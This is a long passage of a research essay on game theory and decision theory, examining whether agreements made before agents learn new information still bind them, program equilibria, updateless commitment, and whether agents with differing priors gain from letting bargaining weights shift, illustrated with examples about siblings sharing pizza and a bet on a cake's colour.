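In 1971, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public information can make everyone worse off by destroying the chance to insure. Suppose a flood will ruin one of two farmers' fields, each equally likely. A crop is worth 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of their income. Without insurance, each farmer has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, so their expected utility is 5. If they agree to share the surviving crop, each is certain to get 50, which gives a utility of about 7.07. But if a reliable forecast names the field before they sign, the lucky farmer won't sign. Each farmer's expected utility before the forecast is then only 5.

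The siblings face the same problem. Each expects 5 if they agree before the toss, but only 3.5 if they bargain afterwards. The Alice and Bob who toss a coin for 10 units of resources lose much less by bargaining after the toss. Compared with a constant weight of 2.33 on Bob's utility, Alice loses about 1% on average and Bob even less. The siblings lose more because their weights move further. Bargaining afterwards gives the younger sibling's utility a relative weight of either 0.4 or 2.5, while Bob's utility gets 1.92 or 2.72. Agents whose weights would hardly move therefore have little reason to argue about whether to fix them early.

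The farmers would lose nothing if the forecast came out after they had signed. The siblings even need to learn who is hungry to carry out their agreement. The Hirshleifer effect is a problem only for agents who learn before they agree and then bargain using what they know.

### What programs can enforce

A court can hold the lucky farmer to the insurance contract. Without a court, the siblings could instead rely on the fact that they share a pizza every week. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the usual strategy for repeated games, in which each player cooperates until someone defects, then never cooperates again.

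Suppose the siblings give the whole pizza to the hungry one each week, but if anyone ever insists on half, they split it equally from then on. If a fair coin decides who is hungry each week, the sibling who isn't hungry can gain 2 tonight by insisting on half, but loses an expected 1.5 every week afterwards. Keeping to the rule is better for that sibling if next week's pizza matters at least 4/7 (about 57%) as much as tonight's. But if the older sibling is hungry 80% of the time, the younger one expects 2 a week from the rule and 2.6 from equal splits, so when not hungry, the younger one does better by insisting on half, however much future weeks matter. Both would keep to the terms they would have bargained for at those odds if each values next week's pizza at least about two thirds as much as tonight's.

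Many interactions happen only once, and readable programs can enforce agreements in those cases. Tennenholtz's folk theorem describes what they can achieve. For two players, let

*v*ᵢ = the minimum, over the other player's strategies, of the most that player *i* can get in response

where strategies can include randomising. This is the lowest payoff that the other player can force on player *i*, and it is also the most that player *i* can guarantee. A program equilibrium can give the players expected payoffs *x*₁ and *x*₂ if their programs can produce those payoffs together and

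*x*₁ ≥ *v*₁ and *x*₂ ≥ *v*₂

The proof extends the program that compares texts. Each program contains the same plan. If the other program's text matches its own, it plays its part of the plan. Otherwise, it plays the strategy that holds the other player, *i*, to *v*ᵢ. A player who submits anything else gets at most *v*ᵢ, so can't gain. Payoffs below *v*ᵢ are impossible in equilibrium, because the player could submit a program that ignores the opponent and guarantees *v*ᵢ.

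To apply this to the pizza, suppose each sibling can always grab a quarter of it, and the rest goes to waste unless they cooperate. A quarter is worth 2.5 to the hungry sibling and 1 to the other. If they submit programs before a fair toss, each can secure an average of 1.75. Programs that give everything to the hungry sibling are worth 5 to each, so they easily form an equilibrium. If the siblings write their programs after the toss, the one who isn't hungry must get at least 1, which means at least a quarter of the pizza. The hungry one can then get at most three quarters. Even if they always reach that outcome, each sibling's average over both results of the toss is only

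½ × 7.5 + ½ × 1 = 4.25

An early agreement can therefore bind later, in the sense that the programs still run after the coin has landed. They give one sibling nothing, an outcome that sibling would have refused by then.

But the theorem doesn't determine which agreement the siblings should make. With programs written before the toss, they can sustain payoffs of 5 each, 6.3 for the older and 1.75 for the younger, the reverse, or any mixture of these. The ratio of the weights behind those outcomes can be anything from 2:5 to 5:2. They can also sustain an outcome in which each grabs a quarter of the pizza and the other half is wasted, which doesn't maximize the weighted sum of their utilities for any positive weights. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that players face the same problem under the folk theorem for repeated games, where they must choose among a vast number of equilibria.

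The theorem also sets a weaker condition on an agreement than a bargain would. A sibling whose chance of being hungry is below 2/7 (about 29%) prefers an equal split to a rule that gives everything to the hungry sibling. But that sibling's program can secure only a quarter of the pizza, so the rule remains an equilibrium until the chance falls below 2/17 (about 12%). Between these two thresholds, programs can hold a sibling to a rule that the sibling would have rejected in favour of an equal split.

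All of this requires that the siblings can't replace their programs after the toss. Letting someone read your code shows them what it will do if it runs, but it doesn't stop you from running something else. If either sibling can submit a new program after learning who is hungry, both are in the same position as siblings who write their programs after the toss.

Parties who can't lock in their programs at the same time might do so gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a kind of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before continuing. They suggest that this suits software, because programmers can commit lines of code in turn. The players have to plan the steps so that nobody ever gains by stopping, and determining whether such a plan exists can be computationally very hard. The siblings would also have to finish before the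 coin lands.

### When each party knows something the others don't

So far, both siblings could see who was hungry. Now suppose that a separate coin toss determines whether each sibling is hungry, and only that sibling sees the result. They would like to give the pizza to the hungry one and split it if they are equally hungry, which would be worth 4.25 to each on average. But a sibling who isn't hungry gets more pizza by claiming to be, whatever the other one says. If both always claim to be hungry, they split the pizza every time, which is worth 3.5 to each on average.

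Unless lying carries a penalty, no other rule for dividing the pizza does better for both siblings. Siblings want as much pizza as they can get whether or not they are hungry, so a rule that gives them no reason to lie has to give each of them the same expected share in either case. On average, the pizza then does no more good than it would if they ignored hunger.

*A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* shows that weighted sums cause this problem quite generally. Unless one party has all the weight, at least one party has a positive weight of no more than half the total. Whatever the others report, any such party does at least as well by reporting an extreme version of its preferences as by reporting them truthfully, and often does better. The constant weights that ex ante efficiency requires therefore reward exaggeration.

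The parties can encourage honesty by giving up some efficiency. Arieli and colleagues discuss a planner handing out two objects to people whose valuations are private. When everyone prefers the same object, the best rule that keeps people honest uses lotteries to find out how strongly they prefer it. No constant weights can justify those lotteries, so the result isn't efficient ex ante.

Payments are another option. *Interim Efficient Mechanisms for Public Decision Making in a Discrete Framework* (Perez-Nievas, 2000) considers a group deciding whether to go ahead with a public project. It shows that the efficient honest rules work like votes that carry more weight when the voter pays more tax, so people who care more can get more influence, but only by paying for it. Distant agents who never interact have no obvious way to pay such a tax.

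Private information can also create a conflict between efficiency and guaranteeing everyone what they could have had after learning. Perez-Nievas calls this guarantee a voluntary participation constraint, and notes that in many problems no rule that satisfies it is efficient ex post, which is the most lenient of the three standards of efficiency. If every party is owed this guarantee, the group may therefore have to accept waste.

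Programs can sometimes avoid the problem. In 2013, Françoise Forges proved a folk theorem for games with private information in which players can make commitments that depend on one another's commitments. The theorem covers only payoffs that nobody can improve on by pretending to be a different type. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton added programs that can reveal private information only if the other program does too. If each sibling's program can prove how hungry its owner is, it can show the proof only to a program that will show its own and follow the plan. Neither sibling can then lie about their hunger, and both can expect 4.25 again.

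This works only for information that a program can prove. A sibling's medical readings might qualify, but an agent's deepest values may leave no record that others would trust. Timing also matters. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) studies how private information interacts with when people commit to a rule. If the siblings choose a rule before they know their own appetites, neither has anything to hide while they negotiate. If they choose afterwards, even a proposal can reveal information, because a sibling who suggests giving everything to the hungry one is probably hungry.

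This can also undermine a rule the parties have already adopted. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of an efficient rule that everyone might vote to abandon. At the interim stage, a rule is efficient if no alternative is better for every type each party might have been. But only the actual types get to vote, and a unanimous vote for change can be good news about what the others know. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if it can survive such votes, and they prove that efficient durable rules exist. However, durability doesn't protect an agreement from a single party who wants to leave, such as the sibling who isn't hungry.

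### Programs with incompatible demands

Because so many agreements are possible, the siblings may submit programs with different ones. Suppose each sibling's program requires weights of 5 to 2 in that sibling's favour and punishes any other plan. Both siblings then end up with a quarter of the pizza.

Programs that simulate each other are less fragile than programs that compare texts. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved a folk theorem for simulating programs that share a source of randomness. Without that shared source, simulating programs can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can. But neither result helps when two programs actually have different goals.

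A safe Pareto improvement changes how the players act so that each ends up at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. The siblings could keep their demands but instruct their programs to share the half of the pizza that would otherwise be wasted if the demands clash. A sibling who adds this instruction needn't lower their demand, so they lose nothing when the other program would have given in.

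In 2024, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Nicolas Macé studied such instructions for players who maximise expected utility and submit programs. They showed that, under mild assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that allows renegotiation after a clash. Each is also willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where its own payoff equals the lowest it would get in any efficient outcome. The players can therefore count on at least that payoff without agreeing on a particular compromise, but renegotiation doesn't guarantee them more.

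How much this helps depends on which outcomes are possible. Suppose the pizza arrives as one large piece and one small piece, each sibling demands the large one, and the pizza goes to waste if they clash. If every efficient outcome gives each sibling one piece, each is guaranteed at least the small one. But if the siblings can cut the pizza anywhere, an efficient outcome might give one of them no more than they could grab on their own, so the guarantee adds nothing. Safe Pareto improvements can make disagreement about the weights less harmful, but the parties still have to find the weights some other way.

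### Agents who can't read one another

Superrational agents who are far apart can't submit programs or check what others have submitted, so they have to rely on the link between their decisions. Learning who got lucky can make that link useless, even if the link stays just as strong.

Before the coin lands, the siblings face the same choice. If one commits to giving everything to the hungry sibling, that is evidence that the other has too, and both benefit. After it lands, the sibling who isn't hungry has to decide whether to give up half a pizza, but the hungry one has no similar decision to make. Giving it up may be strong evidence that the hungry sibling would have done the same if the coin had landed the other way. But it didn't land that way, so an agent that has updated on the result gains nothing from this.

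The situation is different if the opposite happened somewhere else. Suppose that a second pair of siblings far away have the same values as the first pair, but there the coin favoured the values that lost here. Suppose also that the loser here cares just as much about how those values do there. Both losers now face the same choice. Giving up half a pizza here costs 2. If doing so raises the probability that the other loser gives up half by *q*, it brings an expected gain of 5*q*, so it is worthwhile if

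5*q* > 2, or *q* > 0.4

This trade needs no earlier commitment, and learning might strengthen the link, because the two losers are in more similar positions than a loser and a winner. But the two losers have different values. If DiGiovanni is right that decisions correlate much more among agents who share values, *q* could easily be below 0.4.

Learning can also reduce *q* directly, as the postal worker's predictions did in Oesterheld's example. Once an agent knows how losers elsewhere usually behave, it can no longer learn much about them from its own choice. The link between its choice and theirs will probably disappear if it finds out what everyone else did, though it may survive if the agent learns only that its values lost here.

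### How early to commit

Treutlein avoids these difficulties by treating cooperation as a single decision that agents don't revisit, whatever they learn later. This is reasonable in a model of how agents divide the gains from cooperation, but it can't settle whether agreements still bind agents after they learn more, because it assumes that they do.

It also leaves out that the agents would have to choose how updateless to be. An agent can ignore everything it learns after some point, ignore only some kinds of information, or ignore nothing. Each option looks good from some starting beliefs and bad from others, so the choice is itself risky.

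The game of Chicken shows what can go wrong. Suppose again that swerving costs a driver 1 and a crash costs each of them 10, and that a driver who keeps going while the other swerves gains 1. A driver who waits to see what the other does will avoid a crash, but an opponent who knows this will simply keep going. A driver who commits to keep going, and thinks that the other will swerve with probability *d*, expects

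*d* × 1 − (1 − *d*) × 10

This beats a certain loss of 1 if *d* is more than 9/11, or about 82%. If each driver starts out 90% sure that the other will swerve, both commit before finding out more, and they crash. Each followed the policy that looked best from their own prior. Thinking more about the other driver might have corrected the mistake, but each had a reason to commit first, because a driver who might learn that the other won't swerve is easier to pressure into swerving.

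Learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore doesn't help, because that decision would depend on what the driver had learned, so an opponent could still exploit it. Defenders of updatelessness can fairly reply that the best policy from a given prior may include learning a lot and responding to it. An agent can allow for mistakes in its prior this way. But the prior still determines in advance which information should affect the agent's actions, and in a complicated world it will leave out possibilities that turn out to matter.

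Another suggestion is to make early commitments unprofitable. If the other driver has committed to going straight and you keep going with a probability of more than 1/11, they expect to lose, and would have done better to agree with you on a coin toss. At that probability, though, you expect to lose about 1.8, instead of the 1 you would lose by swerving. The threat also works only if the other driver foresees it, and a driver who commits in a hurry may not.

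Similar problems arise when agents set weights, because the siblings' terms depend on how early they imagine agreeing. Suppose the older sibling, who turns out to be hungry, imagines agreeing when the odds were even, and the younger imagines agreeing only once they had reached 90%. Both are trying to keep an agreement made in ignorance, but the older expects the whole pizza and the younger offers 58%. If neither will accept less, each ends up with a quarter. If they had bargained on the spot, they would have divided the whole pizza between them.

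An agent that commits early and ignores what it later learns is like one that bets everything on its prior. It does very well in some worlds and terribly in others. An agent that always responds to what it learns avoids the worst outcomes, but it may lose a little to every opponent that commits first. Nobody has shown which kind of agent would keep more of its resources in the long run, and the answer probably depends on how often each meets the other.

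### What would settle the question

For agents that act through programs, whether an early agreement binds depends mostly on those programs. If the parties fixed their programs before learning and can't replace them, the agreement binds. If they wrote the programs after learning, or can still change them, each party gets at least what it can then secure alone. These facts about the programs determine which agreements can last, but not which one the parties should have made.

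For superrational agents, one would need to know how much a losing party's choice reveals about the choices of losing parties elsewhere, and how evenly luck is spread among value systems. To get some idea of the first, researchers could give copies of the same program different goals, tell each that it was on the losing side, and see whether changes that make one copy concede also make the others concede. If losing parties' choices are strongly linked and luck is evenly spread, agents who update will behave much like agents who keep an early agreement, and the dispute will matter little in practice.

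If the luck is one-sided everywhere and nobody committed in time, no such evidence can settle the matter, because updateless agents and agents who update judge the same policy by different beliefs. The winners then can't count on the losers to keep to the early weights, because nothing the losers now care about depends on whether they do, unless they also care about worlds that never came about.

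## Whether agents with different beliefs gain by letting weights move

Even when an agreement is sure to bind, the parties may be wrong to think it benefits them all. Alice and Bob would both rather bet on the colour of their cake than cut it in half, because each expects 27 from the bet and only 20 from half the cake. Each expects this much from the bet because Alice thinks the cake is probably red and Bob thinks it is probably green. If they had the same beliefs, at least one would refuse the bet. Some economists and philosophers therefore doubt that such bets make both parties better off. If these doubts are right, cooperators have much less reason to let their weights move.

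### Agreeing for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling off the duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each must therefore think his chance of winning is more than 5/6 (about 83%), and they can't both be right.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but have conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some hope it will end the old way of life, while others expect it to add a little convenience and leave that way of life alone. Mongin argues that anyone deciding on their behalf needs reasons, that preferences alone aren't reasons, and that the reasons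 behind these preferences conflict. The agreement is therefore not a reason to build the bridge or to refuse to build it.

Such cases are common. Mongin shows that if two people assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, they will agree on some choice for opposite reasons, as long as events can be divided finely enough. Cooperators with different priors and conflicting goals usually meet these conditions.

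In the cake bet, for example, Alice and Bob get 30 units in total whatever the cake's colour, while cutting the cake gives them 20 each, or 40 in total. If they shared a single probability *p* that the cake is red, Alice would expect 30*p* from the bet and Bob 30(1 − *p*). Alice would prefer the bet to cutting the cake only if *p* were above 2/3, and Bob only if *p* were below 1/3, so they would never both prefer it. The totals depend on how one compares Alice's units with Bob's, but these thresholds don't.

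### A test that rules out bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare two trades. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes an apple as much as two bananas and the other likes a banana as much as two apples, so they swap. In the second, two people with a dollar each bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel, because one thinks the probability is 2/3 and the other thinks it is 1/3. The same equations describe both trades, but the two gamblers can't both be right about oil, whereas nobody can be mistaken about liking apples.

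Their No-Betting-Pareto criterion separates the two. A change passes if it meets two conditions:

- Everyone it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some set of probabilities that, if they all held it, would still lead all of them to prefer the change.

Nobody has to hold the shared beliefs. Suppose an inventor is 90% sure that her company will succeed, and an investor thinks the chance is only 30%. He invests the $1 million it needs in return for half of the $10 million profit if it succeeds. He gains on average if the chance of success is above 1/6, and she gains if it is above zero, since she risks nothing. The deal passes because both would gain on average if they agreed on any chance above 1/6, so it doesn't depend on their disagreement.

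Gilboa and colleagues prove that pure bets never pass. In a pure bet, people who all want more of the same good and don't enjoy risk give up a guaranteed amount of it for an uncertain amount, without producing anything. Alice and Bob make a pure bet when they give up their guaranteed halves of the cake.

Gilboa and colleagues also show that if people accept a change that fails the second condition, an observer can design bets that would guarantee a bookmaker a profit from them. For example, suppose the value of a share of the cake rises evenly from 20 for half to 30 for the whole. Someone could then keep up to about 39% of the cake as a fee for settling the bet, and Alice and Bob would still prefer betting to splitting the cake in half.

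### What it costs to refuse the bet

If cooperators may turn down policies that all of them prefer, Critch and Russell's theorem no longer implies that their weights should change, because it covers only Pareto-optimal policies. They need another way to combine their beliefs.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler suggest one. They apply a Pareto condition only to choices for which everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of their probabilities. If Alice and Bob have equal weight in both the sum and the average, the group thinks red and green equally likely and cuts the cake.

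A group that averages beliefs and utilities separately can still learn who predicts well. When Alice gave rain a probability of 0.8 each day and Bob gave it 0.4, two wet days raised her effective weight from 0.5 to 0.8. This group would also give her forecast a weight of 0.8 after those two days, so it would put the chance of rain on the third day at 72%. But it would still count her utility and Bob's equally. Good predictors would gain influence over what the group believes but not over whose goals it serves, which would remove Critch's worry that poor predictors lose influence over the group's goals.

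The drawback is that Alice and Bob each expect to lose 7 by cutting the cake. That gives both a reason to leave for a better deal, which is what Critch wanted Pareto-optimality to prevent. They can also bet with anything else they own.

A group can't avoid the choice by finding a cleverer formula. Mongin describes a theorem about an observer who, like each member, ranks policies using one set of probabilities and one utility function. If the observer also respects every unanimous strict preference, they must take either their probabilities or their utilities from a single member. Critch and Russell's robot avoids this only because its ranking of outcomes depends on the colour of the cake, which neither Alice nor Bob cares about.

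No-Betting-Pareto avoids this problem because it doesn't rank every pair of policies. But its result then depends on the starting point, as the table shows for the cake.

| Change | Alice would gain if the shared chance of red were | Bob would gain if it were | Do both want it, given their own beliefs? | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From no cake to half each | anything | anything | yes | yes |
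| From no cake to the bet | above 0 | below 1 | yes | yes |
| From half each to the bet | above 2/3 | below 1/3 | yes | no |
| From the bet to half each | below 2/3 | above 1/3 | no | no |

If Alice and Bob get no cake without a deal, both the bet and the equal split pass the test. Once they adopt either one, it gives them no reason to switch to the other. Cooperators who want to exclude bets must therefore also agree to compare each policy with one that uses fixed weights, rather than with no deal.

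They must also agree on a list of possible worlds. Suppose Alice and Bob are both certain that the cake isn't blue, but their policy promises each of them a whole cake if it is. The bet now passes, because both would want it if they both expected a blue cake. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Economists could avoid it by considering only averages of people's actual beliefs, as Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong do. Gilboa and colleagues reply that once we know someone is wrong, everyone might be wrong.

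Other restrictions suit cooperators less well. Mongin considers respecting people's shared preferences only when they agree about both the probabilities and the value of the outcomes, which would exclude almost any trade between agents with different goals. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses a condition that applies when people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. Alice and Bob don't, because each wants the cake for themselves.

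All these proposals concern how a third party should treat people's agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society shouldn't use the gentlemen's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel shouldn't take place. The question matters to someone who builds a robot for Alice and Bob and has to decide whether to let it settle their bets. Superrational agents choose for themselves, so the charge of spurious unanimity affects them only if it gives Alice a reason to doubt her own 90%.

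### Disagreement after a full exchange of views

Alice should certainly doubt it if she hasn't yet heard Bob's reasons. Mongin gives the example of an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball thinks the other person probably drew a black one, and so answers 10%. If both give this answer, the observer can infer that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even. The two people can infer this too once they hear each other's answers.

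Here, people agree for the same reason and are still wrong. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes a related objection to the condition that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler use. It argues that the condition can commit a group to a unanimous preference that every member would drop if they pooled their private information. People who share probabilities can therefore still reach an unsound agreement.

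Critch and Russell exclude such cases by assuming that the parties have already taken account of each other's opinions. They add that a persistent disagreement that the machine serving the parties can't resolve would be enough. But by Aumann's theorem, parties with a common prior would have nothing to bet on after a full exchange of views, so their weights would stay fixed. Distant agents with a common prior should also keep their weights fixed, even though they can't exchange views and have seen different things.

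The case for moving weights therefore depends on whether careful agents can have different priors. Gilboa and colleagues cite the large volume of trade in financial markets as evidence that people's beliefs differ, despite results like Aumann's. That volume is good evidence that traders disagree, but much weaker evidence that they would still disagree after sharing everything they knew.

Critch expected priors to differ because people have different genes and cultures. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai notes that we can trust the expectations our genes give us only to the extent that evolution worked like a learner responding to evidence. If he is right, Alice and Bob can pool the evidence reflected in their inherited differences along with their other evidence. Inherited differences that reflect no evidence give Alice no reason to trust her prior more than Bob's or to adopt his,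 but she has to start from some prior. Wei Dai adds that a prior should represent total ignorance, but that specifying one seems to put some information into it.

### Whether similar reasoners can have different priors

Superrational agents must reason alike, which limits how much their priors can differ. Exact copies have the same prior, so they have nothing to bet on. Agents who are only similar could use the same decision method with different priors, just as they use it with different utility functions. Hofstadter's two schoolchildren would still use the same method of division if one had to start with 508 instead of 507.

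But an agent's prior also includes its beliefs about how its choices are linked to other agents' choices. If Alice thinks that Bob will follow whatever policy she follows, and Bob thinks their choices are unrelated, only Alice has a superrational reason to cooperate. Superrational agents must therefore largely agree about how their choices are linked, even if they disagree about other things, such as the colour of a cake.

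Their shared method of reasoning may also determine much of the prior. For example, two agents might both give more probability to worlds that shorter computer programs can generate, but measure length in different programming languages. If ten bits of code can translate either language into the other, neither prior can give any observation more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the probability the other gives it. The ratio of the agents' weights then can't change by more than that factor, however much they observe. The limit is weak if the translation is long, because a hundred bits would allow a factor of about 10³⁰.

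So the differences that give two agents something to bet on also weaken the evidence that their choices are linked. Programs that read one another's code don't face this trade-off, because they can cooperate without being similar. They may also be able to read one another's priors and see how each program arrived at them. If any agents gain from letting weights move, programs like these probably do.

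### Priors as a measure of caring

Suppose Alice and Bob have told each other everything and still disagree. A defender of the bet can say that neither is mistaken, because their priors represent how much they care about each possible world rather than what they believe. Wei Dai's post lists this as one interpretation of probability, in which all possible worlds are real. It fits the mathematics, because expected utility uses probabilities only to multiply utilities. Demski has likewise said that in updateless decision theory, probabilities feel more like a measure of caring.

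A commenter on Demski's post about betting influence applied this idea to coalitions. Suppose the members live through every possible future. Their priors then describe how much they care about each future, and their bets trade influence in one future for influence in another. Cake in the red world and cake in the green world become two different goods, so Alice gives up the one she cares less about to get more of the other.

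The cake example can be rewritten this way without changing anyone's choices. Both parties now give each colour a probability of 1/2. A whole cake is worth 54 to Alice if it is red and 6 if it is green, and half a cake is worth 36 or 4. Bob's values are the same with the colours reversed. Alice still values the bet at ½ × 54 = 27 and the equal split at ½ × 36 + ½ × 4 = 20. But whatever the colour, the bet now gives them 54 units in total, while cutting the cake gives them 40. Both prefer the bet at the same probability, so it also passes the No-Betting-Pareto test.

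The test therefore can't distinguish betting from trading using people's choices alone. It requires a way to separate their probabilities from their utilities. The rewritten example relies on utilities that vary with the state of the world, which Mongin sets aside. Gilboa and colleagues concede that their analysis is useless if probabilities are only parts of a mathematical description of preferences. They reject that view because people ask experts for probabilities and criticise one another's, but rarely do either with tastes.

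Everyday probabilities seem to depend on evidence. If Alice learns that the baker ordered green colouring, she should expect a green cake. The caring interpretation can allow for this because it is about her prior, before any evidence. After seeing the order, she acts for the worlds where the baker placed it, and most of her concern for those worlds may be for the ones with a green cake.

One drawback of this interpretation is that someone who cares mainly about worlds where all past patterns break down tomorrow would be making no mistake. One reader of Wei Dai's post objected that the difference between a creationist and an atheist would become a matter of taste. Another asked what would happen to the fact that coins land heads about half the time. *Probabilities are not the right concept* goes further and questions even everyday probabilities, arguing that a 10% chance of rain doesn't refer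 to any tangible fact about the world.

### Whether the charge lapses

If Alice and Bob disagree only about values, the complaint that one of them must be wrong no longer applies. But Mongin thinks unanimity can be spurious even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In a second version of his bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants only the first result, the other wants only the second, and each accepts the result it dislikes to get the one it wants. Mongin still denies that their agreement settles whether to build the bridge.

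This argument seems too strong for cooperators, because it applies equally to swapping fruit. One person wants the apple and regrets losing the banana, and the other feels the reverse. Mongin defends it by saying that an observer would need a principle beyond the Pareto condition to weigh the two groups' reasons against each other. Cooperators who have settled their starting weights already have one.

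A stronger objection is that if all possible worlds are real, seeing the cake shows an agent which world it is in, and so which part of its policy to carry out, but not which world is actual. When the robot sees a red cake, it gives Alice's utility a weight of 0.9 and Bob's a weight of 0.1 because that is how much each cares about the red world. Neither has gained or lost influence overall, because Bob's utility gets the 0.9 weight in the green world.

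This is a good deal for Bob only if he still cares about the green world while he watches Alice eat the red cake. If he updated in the ordinary way, his values would change, because his concern for the red world would rise from 0.1 to 1. He would then be in the same position as the sibling who isn't hungry, with nothing to gain from keeping the agreement. Treating priors as measures of caring therefore suits updateless agents much better than agents who update, unless the agents who update also care about other worlds. On this interpretation, whether the parties gain from moving weights depends partly on whether an early agreement still binds them.

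This also suggests a way to tell beliefs from values. Suppose Alice and Bob bet separately on each of a hundred cakes, and fifty are red. Each gets 1,500 units, but would have got 2,000 if they had cut every cake. If they conclude that they had the wrong odds, their priors were beliefs about these cakes, and the bets were a mistake. If Bob says that he got what he wanted, because he cares more about worlds where most cakes are green, he is using his prior to express what he values. If the agents are programs, one could check whether their code still assigns any value to worlds they have ruled out.

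Researchers could also test how often disagreements survive a full exchange of views. They could give programs with the same decision procedure different priors, let them share all their evidence and the origins of their priors, and see whether their beliefs converge. If they usually did, cooperators could keep their weights fixed and lose little. Where they didn't, and the programs stopped valuing worlds they had ruled out, the charge of spurious unanimity would still apply, because each program would expect to gain from letting the weights move even though their probabilities couldn't both be right.
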